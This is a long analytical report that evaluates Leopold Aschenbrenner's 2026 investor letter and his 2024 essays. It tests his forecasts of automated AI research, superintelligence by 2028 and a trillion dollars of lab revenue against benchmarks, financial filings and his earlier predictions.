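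The best evidence on the second lag, between coding and other office work, is the Remote Labor Index. It measures how often human judges rate AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, as at least as good as a paid professional's. When researchers released the index in autumn 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% by mid-2026.

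This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond work with clear right answers, because a client's satisfaction with an animation is a matter of taste. The progress is also slower than Aschenbrenner expects inside Anthropic. The ratio of automated to human projects grew about sevenfold in less than a year, while his curve requires a 19-fold increase in five months. He does expect office work to come later, so the slower pace fits his account, but it doesn't show that the remaining gap will close in 12 to 18 months.

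Other tests suggest that the gap is still wide. The research firm SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark covers eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and AI's ability to improve itself. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored just 12% at the start of November. They chose very hard tasks, so AI may be able to do more than 12% of a lawyer's job. But the score shows that AI still had a long way to go at the top of these professions, and superintelligence has to far exceed the best people in all of them.

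The lags are also in some tension with the rest of the forecast. If 12 to 18 months is the delay at the normal pace of progress, then making three years of progress in one year should shorten it to four to six months. If the delay comes from slow adoption of AI by companies or a shortage of good training tasks, faster research may hardly shorten it. Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence is more plausible in the first case than in the second.

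### Groups of agents that work for weeks

Aschenbrenner also expects AI to take over office work because agents will increasingly work in large, lasting groups, which the letter calls "highly persistent multi-agent" systems. According to 晓静, he compares most of today's agents to interns who need frequent instructions and corrections. A persistent group would be more like a department, with hundreds of agents working for days or weeks while a manager agent divides up the tasks and coordinates the results. In one example, three groups handle a company's market research, its product development, and its data analysis and operations, passing work to each other without waiting for a person.

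Huxiu reports that Aschenbrenner's fund already runs hundreds of copies of Claude that share a task board, at a cost of nearly $50,000 a day. The much larger group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem shows that agents can sustain difficult work together for days. Most departments, however, have nothing like a proof checker to reject bad steps.

Long projects fail easily without reliable checks. Suppose a project has 100 steps in sequence, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The project succeeds only 37% of the time. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate rises to about 90%. A group of agents can therefore be far more dependable than a single agent if some of them are good at spotting errors.

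Epoch AI's results are discouraging on this point. A manager agent that prefers its own output to better human work may also choose badly between two reports from its subordinates. If one agent mistakes a faulty setup for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did, the others may spend a week building on it. Adding agents helps with searching and dividing up the work, but it does little to correct errors of judgment that all the agents share, and copies of the same model are likely to share many.

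Success in mathematics may not carry over to office work because, as Kannegieter objected in 2024, most real work gives a model no clear signal to learn from. To train a model to write business plans, the lab needs people or another model to judge them, or it has to wait and see whether the businesses succeed. People are expensive, models have the weaknesses that Hong found, and waiting takes years.

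Aschenbrenner could reply that the automated researchers' job would be to solve this problem. They could look for a way to teach AI law even if no AI was good at it yet. This is reasonable, and the rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that labs have already found methods that work to some extent. But the researchers would need a way to tell whether a new model gives better legal advice than the last one. Once models are better than most lawyers, fewer people can judge that, and disagreements between those people matter more. In medicine and biology, some answers also depend on slow experiments.

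Automated AI research makes superintelligence in 2028 possible, but does not by itself make it likely. AI could first become superhuman in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research while remaining merely good at jobs where success is hard to define, which would be an enormous change but not superintelligence.

### Chips, factories and robots

Aschenbrenner expects a second stage to begin in 2028, in which AI speeds up the production of hardware as well as algorithms. According to 晓静, AI would help design chips and build chip factories and data centers, and robots would gradually take over construction and maintenance. Huxiu adds that he expects the first robots to work on data centers and chip factories, because these would supply more computing power. Each new data center could then run more AI to design the next generation of chips.

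Some chip work has already become easier. Huxiu reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told investors that Claude had needed only three days to get AMD's chips working, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months. Brown was selling shares at the time. The work was also on software for existing chips, so it shows that a lab can switch suppliers more easily, not that AI can manufacture more chips. A new chip design still has to be made in a factory that takes years to build and depends on machines that only a few suppliers can make.

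The letter's evidence on robots comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark that tests robot control in simulation. GPT-6 Astra scored about 29, and two months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 65 without special training for it. Aschenbrenner sees this as an early sign of general-purpose models for robots.

The rise is impressive, but it is between models from two companies, so it doesn't measure two months of progress. Fable 5.2 also beat OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by a wide margin on Epoch AI's tasks, which suggests that part of the difference on RoboDojo comes from Claude's strengths. The lack of special training is more informative, because it means general improvements in models can carry over to controlling a robot's movements, at least in simulation. Huxiu remarks that an entire industry lies between a simulated benchmark and the physical world. Real objects slip, bend and break in ways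 a simulator may not reproduce.

Even a breakthrough in robotics would spread more slowly than ChatGPT did. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT on the day it came out, but someone has to manufacture the motors, batteries and hands for each new robot. If the breakthrough comes in late 2027, as Aschenbrenner expects, few robots are likely to be building data centers in 2028.

Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence doesn't depend on the physical stage, which begins in the same year, 2028, too late to add much computing power before 2029. Superintelligence in 2028 would therefore have to come almost entirely from better algorithms running on chips made by people. He seems to accept that factories will change more slowly than software. In the letter he expects the chipmaker TSMC to keep earning very large profits for several years before AI-designed plants replace its own.

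## The revenue forecast as a test of the timeline

Aschenbrenner predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together pass $1 trillion in run-rate revenue by the end of 2027. This is one of his easiest predictions to check because revenue appears in company accounts, while people could argue for years about whether an AI researcher is superhuman. The revenue forecast is a good test of his timeline only if revenue closely follows progress in AI.

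### How the letter turns progress into revenue

Aschenbrenner fitted a curve relating the labs' revenue to AI progress, and he uses it to estimate either one from the other. 凤凰网 reports that if AI makes three years' worth of progress in 2027, the curve predicts $6.3 trillion in revenue for the two companies. He calls this a naive model. Allowing for the time businesses take to adopt new technology lowers the figure to about $2 trillion, and his forecast is half that.

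He also uses the curve in reverse, to infer AI progress from expected revenue. Professional investors expect Anthropic's revenue run-rate to be $120 billion to $200 billion at the end of 2027, which on his curve corresponds to 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. He concludes that investors are betting that AI progress will nearly stall.

These numbers are close to what you get if revenue grows 3.7-fold with each normal year of progress. The table below is a reconstruction that uses that growth rate. It starts from Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate in October and adds $40 billion for OpenAI, whose run-rate Fortune (2026) put at over $40 billion in August.

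| Progress in 2027 | Anthropic | Both companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | $120 billion | $179 billion |
| 0.6 years | $178 billion | $265 billion |
| 1 year | $300 billion | $448 billion |
| 1.6 years | $657 billion | $981 billion |
| 3 years | $4.1 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

By this rule, $1 trillion takes only about 1.6 years of progress, which is within Aschenbrenner's estimate of the current pace. The labs could therefore reach his revenue target without further acceleration, so reaching it wouldn't confirm that 2027 had brought three years of progress. But if businesses adopt AI as slowly as he allows for, $1 trillion would take more progress than the table suggests.

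So far the rule has worked tolerably well over six months and badly over three. If AI has been progressing at 1.5 to 2 times its normal pace, revenue should have grown by 63% to 92% a quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, above that range, and by 47% in the third, below it. Over the two quarters it grew about 3.6-fold, near the top of the predicted range. But a curve is easy to fit to two things that have both been rising fast, so this record doesn't show that the rule will hold for revenue fifty times as large.

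### What investors' forecasts reveal

The inference about investors works only if they share Aschenbrenner's curve. Someone could expect AI to improve enormously in 2027 and still forecast $150 billion for Anthropic, because businesses may be slow to use it or competitors may force prices down.

His own allowance for slow adoption shows how much this matters, because it cuts the curve's result by about two-thirds. If investors' forecasts of $120 billion to $200 billion include the same cut, they would be $380 billion to $630 billion without it, or 1.2 to 1.6 years of progress under the 3.7-fold rule. The right allowance is probably smaller for a smaller jump in capability, because businesses would have less to absorb. Even so, the forecasts are consistent with anything from almost no progress to a year of faster-than-normal progress.

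Competition has already affected Anthropic's revenue. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan, or roughly a tenth. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) attributes the slower growth to OpenAI gaining market share, Anthropic running short of computing power, and some businesses moving to cheaper open models. None of these causes implies that AI was improving more slowly.

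Share prices are even harder to interpret than revenue forecasts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the annual return over ten years from buying Anthropic at a reported valuation of $2 trillion. If revenue next year is about $82 billion, the return is 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If revenue is $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9%. The same price could therefore suit a buyer who expects fast growth but wants a high return for the risk, or one who expects much less growth and accepts a poor return.

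Investors in Anthropic face plenty of risk. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and Damodaran notes that its credit rating is BB+, just below investment grade. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue that these commitments make such a valuation hard to justify. This risk could explain why investors would pay less for the shares, but it doesn't explain a low revenue forecast, which slow adoption and competition explain better.

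### Two routes to a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner offers two ways to picture revenue on this scale. One starts from the roughly $30 trillion that the world's white-collar workers earn each year. A trillion dollars is 3.3% of that, but AI would have to do a larger share of the work, since companies will want to pay less for AI than for people. If they paid a fifth as much, AI would have to do about 17% of all white-collar work, measured by pay, by the end of 2027. This estimate assumes AI only replaces existing work, but companies may also buy analysis or software that they could never have afforded to pay people to produce.

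The other route needs 50,000 people, about 0.03% of the US workforce, each using $20 million worth of Claude a year. Aschenbrenner bases this level of use on Anthropic's staff. 新智元's *Anthropic将成全球最赚钱公司！25岁AI股神167页绝密信刷屏* (2026) reports that each employee uses an average of $2.2 million worth per month, including agents that run in the background.

The $20 million is almost certainly at list prices. It can't be what the computing power costs Anthropic, because the company spends about $420 million a month on running Claude for internal use, which would cover only 191 people at $2.2 million each. With a gross margin of 86%, the same use costs Anthropic about $2.8 million. Anthropic's staff have shown that one person can use this much AI, but not that it is worth $20 million a year to a paying customer.

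Today's customers are far from this level of spending. Damodaran counts about 1,900 businesses that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner's whole fund was spending at a rate of about $18 million a year in mid-November, down from a peak of $23 million. Although Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028, his fund spends less than he expects a single heavy user to spend.

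### The growth rate

Suppose Anthropic contributes $600 billion of the trillion, a somewhat smaller share than it currently has of the two companies' revenue. Its run-rate would have to grow 7.4-fold from $81 billion in fourteen months, or 15.4% a month.

| Growth per month | Basis | Run-rate in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8–6.7% | Investors' forecasts | $120–200 billion |
| 7.6% | Reported recent average | $226 billion |
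| 14% | October 2026 | About $510 billion |
| 15.4% | Needed for $600 billion | $600 billion |

The starting figure is sound. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* by Ehsan (2026) takes it from an amended filing for Anthropic's share sale and calculates that the run-rate was about $71 billion a month earlier, which gives the 14% monthly growth.

The reported average of 7.6% is harder to confirm. Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion in May, so it grew by an average of roughly 10% to 11% a month through October. But growth must have been slow in late summer, before the jump in October, because third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, only slightly less than the run-rate at the end of September. An average that includes the slow weeks and leaves out October could well be about 7.6%.

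October's growth rate, if it continued for fourteen months, would take Anthropic most of the way to $600 billion, but one good month is weak evidence that it will continue. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so a short burst of activity can raise the figure substantially. Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Still, even growth of 7.6% a month would beat the investors' forecasts that Aschenbrenner cites, so he may be right that those forecasts are too low even if he is wrong about the trillion.

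Anthropic would also need enough chips. According to figures from the letter reported by 新智元, each gigawatt of computing power costs about $14 billion a year and brings in $24 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need 3.4 gigawatts to bring in $81 billion a year and 25 to bring in $600 billion. If its computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips, it would have about 14 gigawatts by December 2027. To reach $600 billion, each gigawatt would then have to bring in about $44 billion a year, nearly twice as much as now.

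That is possible, because more capable models can do more valuable work on the same chips. Anthropic could also move chips from research to serving customers, which accounts for only $961 million of the $3.29 billion a month it spends on computing power. But this would slow the research that Aschenbrenner expects to produce the better models his timeline depends on.

### Whether the labs can keep their prices

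The investor Gavin Baker called the letter great but pointed out that all the fund's main bets depend on the leading labs remaining few and keeping their pricing power. Stronger competition could quickly push the price of AI down toward its cost. Usage that brings in $1 trillion at a gross margin of 86% would bring in about $140 billion if sold at cost. Customers would use more AI at lower prices, but usage would have to grow to about seven times its original level to bring in $1 trillion again.

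Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to lose most of its value because AI will be able to design chips and write the software that now ties customers to Nvidia's products. 凤凰网 also reports that critics ask why the same wouldn't happen to Anthropic and OpenAI, since competitors should be able to catch up with them too if AI makes engineering expertise cheap.

Aschenbrenner compares the labs to makers of jet engines, and the businesses that build products on their models to airlines. Airlines compete away most of their profits, while the few companies able to build the engines can charge a lot for them. He accepts that old models become cheap, but argues that each new one can do work no earlier model could, and that customers will pay for that. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old.

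That figure is the best evidence for his comparison, though it also shows how quickly a lab could lose its revenue if it fell behind. Many companies can easily send their requests to a different model, whereas an airline can't quickly replace its engines. Anthropic's five largest customers account for a quarter of its revenue, which gives them strong bargaining power.

Faster progress could help a leader by making its newest model stand out more. If progress were three times as fast, a competitor three months behind would lag by nine months of progress at the normal pace. But the competitor could still do the same work three months later, so the leader would have to keep earning high prices from one short lead after another. Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic is already a few months ahead of OpenAI at using AI in its own research, yet it was OpenAI that gained market share in the third quarter.

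The labs have a better answer to the Nvidia comparison. They own the AI that competitors would use to catch up, and could refuse to sell their best models to anyone. This would protect their lead at the expense of the revenue Aschenbrenner forecasts.

### Errors in the financial figures

The letter may overstate Anthropic's cash because it counts the proceeds of the share sale. At the price range in the November filing, the sale would have raised up to about $64 billion, bringing the total to $196 billion. The site FourWeekMBA, which caught that error, also found one about Sharon AI, a computing company that was the fund's largest disclosed stock holding at the end of September. Aschenbrenner writes that Nvidia guarantees Sharon AI at least $4.9 billion in revenue. Sharon AI's filing gives a maximum of $4.88 billion, which depends on delivery and on how much of the time the equipment is running.

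Neither error directly affects the trillion-dollar forecast, which depends more on two other figures. Aschenbrenner gives Anthropic's overall margin as 42%, which supports his prediction that the company could become the world's most profitable by the end of 2027. That margin is calculated after the cost of computing power but before other expenses. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Even by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable costs, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

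He also writes that the short-term rent for Nvidia's H100 chip has risen to more than $5 an hour and could reach hundreds of dollars as AI does more valuable work. Ornn Data recorded $3.10 on 25 November, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected $2.16 for December 2028. The H100 will be an old chip by then, so a falling rent wouldn't prove that computing power had become plentiful. But these traders don't expect the shortage that his highest prices depend on.

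### What a miss would show

The labs could miss $1 trillion even if AI improves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. If an automated researcher arrived in December 2027, most businesses would still be deciding how to use the models they bought that spring. A lab with such a system might also prefer to use it for its own research. Anthropic's internal use already takes up about 30% of the computing power that runs Claude.

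A narrow miss would mean even less because Anthropic's run-rate for the end of December covers the four weeks around Christmas, and the company warns that holidays can affect the figure. OpenAI may use a different formula, so the sum of the two companies' run-rates is also imprecise. Quarterly revenue would be a steadier guide. If Anthropic is on course for $600 billion, it should report about $130 billion for the last quarter of 2027, nearly eight times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

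A large miss would be more informative alongside figures for prices and usage. Suppose the two companies reach only $300 billion. If usage had grown thirtyfold while prices collapsed, Baker would have been right about competition, and the technology might still be on schedule. If the labs had chips to spare and customers wanted little more AI even at lower prices, it would be much harder to believe that the models could do most of an office worker's job.

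## What changed between the 2024 essays and the 2026 letter

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. In November 2026, he gave the same date, although much of his reasoning had changed.

| | June 2024 essays | November 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or its nearest equivalent | AGI by the end of 2027 | A superhuman automated AI researcher by the end of 2027; no reported date for AGI |
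| Superintelligence | By the end of the decade, or 2028 in the fast case | 2028 |
| Definition | AI that can do an AI researcher's work, or nearly any remote job | AI that does 95% of Anthropic's research by itself and then surpasses human researchers |
| Method | Extrapolate chips and algorithms, and compare the total with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Extrapolate how much research AI does inside the labs, and estimate the speed-up |
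| Main evidence | Training compute, gains in efficiency, exam scores | Agent-hours, code output, METR's estimate for Anthropic, results in mathematics |
| Bottlenecks admitted | Training data, chips for experiments, the last parts of the job, ideas getting harder to find | Chips for experiments, human judgment |
| Role of government | Takes charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028 | Does not affect the fund's investment timetable |
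| Stated confidence | "Strikingly plausible", with large error bars | Two to six years of progress in 2027, from a curve he calls a hypothesis |

### The same date for different reasons

Aschenbrenner still thinks effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, and that AI will automate AI research before most other work. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essays, he wrote that automating AI research would be "enough" to start the feedback loop, and he relies on the same sequence in the letter.

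In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected ordinary trends to bring AI close to a researcher's level, and most of the acceleration to come afterward. His 2026 forecast depends on the acceleration coming first, before the end of 2027. At the normal pace, 2024 and 2025 together added two OOMs of effective compute. If 2026 ran at 1.5 times that pace, it added another 1.5, and his median forecast for 2027 is three more. That would bring the total since GPT-4 to about 6.5 OOMs. His best guess in 2024 was five, with a range of three to six. At the normal pace, AI would not reach 6.5 OOMs until the middle of 2030.

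This count is a reconstruction, and Aschenbrenner has never stated exactly how much effective compute an automated researcher needs. Part of the increase may come from a higher standard, since he now expects a superhuman researcher and not just a competent one. Even so, the 2027 date now depends more on AI speeding up research. In 2024, someone could doubt that speedup and still accept AGI by 2027, but anyone who doubts it now has little reason to accept the letter's date.

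### A smaller change in the date of superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's detailed schedule moved by much less than two years. The second chapter of Situational Awareness already had a fast case, with AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, and a slower one in which AI gradually takes over the research. The change looks like about two years if 2028 is compared with the introduction to the essays, where he predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade.

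The 2026 letter closely follows the slower case in the 2024 essays, with every step at the early end of its old range. Aschenbrenner now sees a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, which he had expected for 2026–27. For 2027, he forecasts 95% automation and three years of progress in one year, which matches the more than 90% automation and threefold pace he had expected for 2027–28. He now forecasts superintelligence in 2028, having previously expected it in 2028–29.

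Only part of that agreement is a success for the 2024 forecast. METR independently measured the current speed-up, at least for Anthropic, and its estimate of about 1.9 is within the range Aschenbrenner gave two years earlier. The 95% figure comes from a curve he didn't fit to data, so its similarity to "more than 90%" shows only that his view hasn't changed since 2024.

### From inputs to measured automation

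In the essays, Aschenbrenner had to assume that another jump in chips and algorithms would produce something like a researcher. In the letter, he can point to research that AI is already doing, which is much closer to what he is predicting.

His new data, however, cover a far shorter period. The 2024 trend in training compute went back about 15 years, and he extended it by four. His best-known figure for Anthropic, the number of agent-hours per researcher-hour, runs only from February to August 2026. He predicts 95% automation 15 months after the record ends, which is more than twice as long as the record itself. Huxiu objects that he is still drawing straight lines on a logarithmic scale and has only changed what is on the vertical axis. The objection is fair for the agent-hours, but the forecast also uses METR's estimate, which measures results.

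The new evidence is also harder for outsiders to verify than the published estimates of GPT-4's training compute, because most of it comes from the labs.

### Data, government and confidence

In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried most about a shortage of training data, but it isn't among the obstacles reported in accounts of his 2026 letter. He has good reason to worry less about it now, because models kept improving. He also foresaw that they would improve partly by thinking for much longer about each problem. Within months of the essays, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a retrospective on the essays, counts this among his best predictions.

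He may have had a head start, since he had worked at OpenAI until that April. He wrote that the essays drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that when he published, the labs had not yet agreed on how important long reasoning was. The prediction was good even allowing for what he heard from friends.

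The government is almost absent from the 2026 letter's timetable. In *IV. The Project*, the 2024 chapter on the state's role, Aschenbrenner argued that no startup could handle superintelligence. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He expected all of this to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

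He now expects private labs to earn a trillion dollars and build superintelligence in those same years. Huxiu says the most obvious exemption in his logic is that he treats a government project as inevitable but leaves it out of the timetable for his own investments. A government that took control of Anthropic could limit what the company sold and what its shareholders earned. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* suggests the two positions are compatible if the fund is a bet on making money before the state steps in. That would explain the investments, but the revenue forecast for December 2027 still depends on the state not intervening before then.

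Aschenbrenner sounds more certain in public than in the details of either document. In Stephen Witt's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), a New Yorker profile, Aschenbrenner calls 2027 "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal". He states this much more firmly than his curve, which he describes as a hypothesis. The essays also combine firm slogans with large error bars.

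### How the 2024 predictions turned out

The essays contain enough dates and numbers to grade. Some predictions are already due, and others can only be checked for progress.

| Subject | Original wording | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | "~0.5 OOMs/year" | Every year | Met |
| Largest clusters | "~1M" H100 equivalents, "~1 GW", "$10s of billions" | About 2026 | Probably met |
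| Spending on AI infrastructure | "~$500B" | About 2026 | Met |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | "could be north of $1T annually" | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Electricity | "American electricity production will have grown tens of percent" | End of the decade | Not yet due |
| AI revenue | "AI will drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" | 2025–26 | Partly met |
| Expert-level tests | "I expect this benchmark to fall as well, in the next generation or two" | One or two model generations | Met |
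| Agents as remote workers | "something that looks more like an agent, like a coworker" | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Security at the labs | "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" | June 2026 | Missed, on public evidence |
| Government project | "some form of government AGI project" | 2027–28 | Not yet due |

**Computing power and clusters.** In 2024 Aschenbrenner extrapolated a trend of half an OOM a year in the compute used to train one model, which is tenfold growth over two years. Huxiu reports a chart in the letter that shows computing capacity in service rising 15-fold, from 0.5 gigawatts in 2024 to 7.5 in 2026. The total probably covers OpenAI and Anthropic, because dividing each company's run-rate revenue by the letter's figure for its revenue per kilowatt-hour ($1.30 for OpenAI and $2.70 for Anthropic) gives roughly 3.5 gigawatts each. Newer chips do more with each watt, so computing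 power has grown by more than 15-fold. The chart measures total capacity rather than the compute used to train one model, but labs could hardly have built so much capacity without being able to train much larger models.

The evidence on single clusters is less direct. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected the largest cluster in about 2026 to be equivalent to a million H100s. According to Huxiu, SpaceX leases about 325,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If each chip is worth two or three H100s, the total is equivalent to 650,000 to 975,000 H100s. By his rule of thumb of about $50,000 per chip, including the building and power, these chips would cost about $16 billion. Huxiu doesn't specify whether they are all on one site, but his estimate was so rough that coming this close counts in his favor.

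Huxiu credits him with predicting a trillion-dollar cluster for around 2027. He actually dated that cluster to about 2030.

Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* uses a baseline of $765 billion in AI capital spending for 2026, about 50% more than the $500 billion Aschenbrenner projected. He expected spending to double every year, so this puts it roughly seven months ahead of his schedule. Goldman Sachs estimated the figure from Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales, but spending would still be ahead of schedule unless the estimate is far too high.

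His forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 therefore looks likely. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* already puts US spending on software, computers and data centers above $1 trillion a year, though much of that software is unrelated to AI. His later forecasts are more doubtful. He expected $2 trillion by about 2028 and $8 trillion by 2030, while Goldman Sachs' baseline eventually rises to only $1.6 trillion a year.

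**Electricity.** American electricity production had grown barely 5% in the decade before the essays, and utilities expected 4.7% growth over the next five years. Aschenbrenner thought they were badly underestimating demand from AI. The Information reports that, after about 20 years of almost flat demand, investor-owned utilities now plan to spend $1.1 trillion over five years, twice their rate over the previous decade.

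*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites an S&P Global estimate that data centers drew 22% more power from the grid in 2025. If data centers use about 5% of the country's electricity, that increase adds only about 1% to total demand. Growth of "tens of percent" by 2030 would need several years of much faster growth. Aschenbrenner was right that power would be a tighter constraint than most people expected, but he was too optimistic about how quickly companies could get around it. He wrote that a modern gas plant takes about two years to build, but the wait for a large gas turbine has since reached six years.

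**Revenue.** Aschenbrenner expected a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft to reach a $100 billion revenue run-rate from AI around mid-2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that revenue was well behind his forecast. That spring, OpenAI's run-rate was just over $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion to $20 billion.

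By October Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, and the two companies together were above $120 billion. The industry passed his $100 billion mark a few months late, and no single company is known to have done so. He also named the wrong kind of company, since a startup grew fastest. If Anthropic keeps growing at October's rate of 14% a month, it will pass $100 billion on its own around the end of the year.

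Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that businesses would find early models awkward to use and would put off reorganizing their work around them. Revenue would then jump when agents arrived that could simply join a team. Anthropic's revenue did quadruple in about half a year, but the surge was mostly in coding. Huxiu reports that the letter puts coding revenue at about $90 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the two companies' total.

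**Expert-level tests.** In 2024, Aschenbrenner named GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, as one of the hardest tests left. The best model then scored about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with PhDs in the relevant field. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so models passed the experts about when he had expected. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far harder than any exam he had discussed.

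**Remote workers.** Aschenbrenner's deadline for agents that can join a company and finish projects on their own is the end of 2027. Agents are closest to this in programming. The $90 billion from coding equals about 15% of what Americans earn in software, IT and data science, according to the letter, though that doesn't mean agents do 15% of the work. The evidence outside programming is weaker. By mid-2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index met clients' standards on about one freelance project in six. Progress would have to be much faster than the index has recorded for an agent to be able to do nearly any remote job within a year.

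**Security.** In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. No such leak is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none happened, because victims of successful espionage may never find out. But the deadline has passed without confirmation, so the prediction shouldn't count as a success or as public evidence that his model works.

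Huxiu counts the warning as partly confirmed because several labs later improved their security. That shows the labs took the danger seriously, but it doesn't confirm that the leak happened. The progress of Chinese labs doesn't confirm it either. The *Scorecard* put DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best open models three to six months behind the leading American ones in June, but it also cites Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek's designs included real innovations. Some American companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, but a lab can do that without stealing secret methods.

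The *Scorecard* grades as clearly wrong a related prediction that open models would fade as the leading labs kept their methods secret. Aschenbrenner actually wrote that open developers would have "a much harder time competing", which leaves more room for argument. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind, and the *Scorecard*'s author conceded that the margin for calling the prediction a clear miss wasn't huge. Whether open models keep up matters more for Aschenbrenner's geopolitical argument than for his dates. If China can reproduce an American model within months, secrecy gives the United States only a short lead.

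**A government project.** The deadline is still a year or two away, but events have mostly gone against the forecast. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order for the "Genesis Mission", which directed national laboratories to use AI in science and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The administration scrapped a rule on the spread of AI chips and announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut, rather than tightening export controls. A project could still begin quickly after a frightening incident, as Aschenbrenner expected, but his forecast that Washington would grow steadily more worried has done badly so far.

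### What the record is worth

Aschenbrenner predicted spending, computing power and test scores well, but was much worse at predicting what governments would do. Both retrospectives reach roughly this conclusion. The *Scorecard* rates three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade. Its author discloses that Claude did a substantial share of the research and drafting. The grades predate the autumn's jump in revenue.

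Some of the successful predictions were less daring than they look. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that anyone who read the chip industry's analysts and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of the infrastructure forecasts. Aschenbrenner himself cited AMD's prediction of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. But he did see further ahead than the utilities, and he combined the evidence into a story with dates when few others would.

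But most of these successes would also have happened if AGI were ten years away. Companies could spend $765 billion on data centers, and models could answer PhD-level questions, without AI coming close to replacing a researcher. The prediction about research speeding up by 1.5 to 2 times bears most directly on the 2027 date.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone in 2024 gave a 20% chance to an automated researcher by the end of 2027. If the speed-up METR found was three times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't, the chance should now be about 43%. If it was only 1.5 times as likely, the chance should be about 27%. METR's estimate is uncertain and covers a single company, so a careful reader would choose a ratio nearer the lower one. Either way, the evidence should move people toward Aschenbrenner's forecast, but not far enough to treat his date as the expected outcome.

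Keeping the same date for over two years is very little evidence by itself that Aschenbrenner's model is good, since a stubborn forecaster would keep it whatever happened. But he listed in advance what could prove him wrong: data running out, agents failing to improve, or long-standing trends breaking. None of these has happened, so he had no obvious reason to move the date.

However, the argument now needs more orders of magnitude of progress than before, and it relies on a large acceleration to make up the difference. Someone attached to the 2027 date could have arrived at the same combination. The most reasonable view is that the record supports Aschenbrenner's model of how fast AI would improve through 2026, but the last step, from a very capable assistant to a researcher that needs no people, still rests largely on the same judgment as in 2024.

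### The fund's results

Aschenbrenner's investment returns are a poor substitute for this record. The fund's 439% gain in the first half of 2026 shows that he expected demand for chips, memory and power to exceed what other investors had priced in. This report already credits him with that prediction about spending, and borrowed money multiplied the return.

Borrowed money also explains much of the collapse. Huxiu reports that the fund had fourfold leverage when its main holdings fell by more than 30% in July. An investor who holds $4 of shares for every $1 of their own loses everything if the shares fall by 25%, while one who hasn't borrowed can wait for a recovery. The fund's brokers demanded more collateral, and within 36 hours it sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. About a day later, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged and the shares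 it had sold rose by between 15% and 29%. Dina reports that the letter gives the fund's July loss as 67%.

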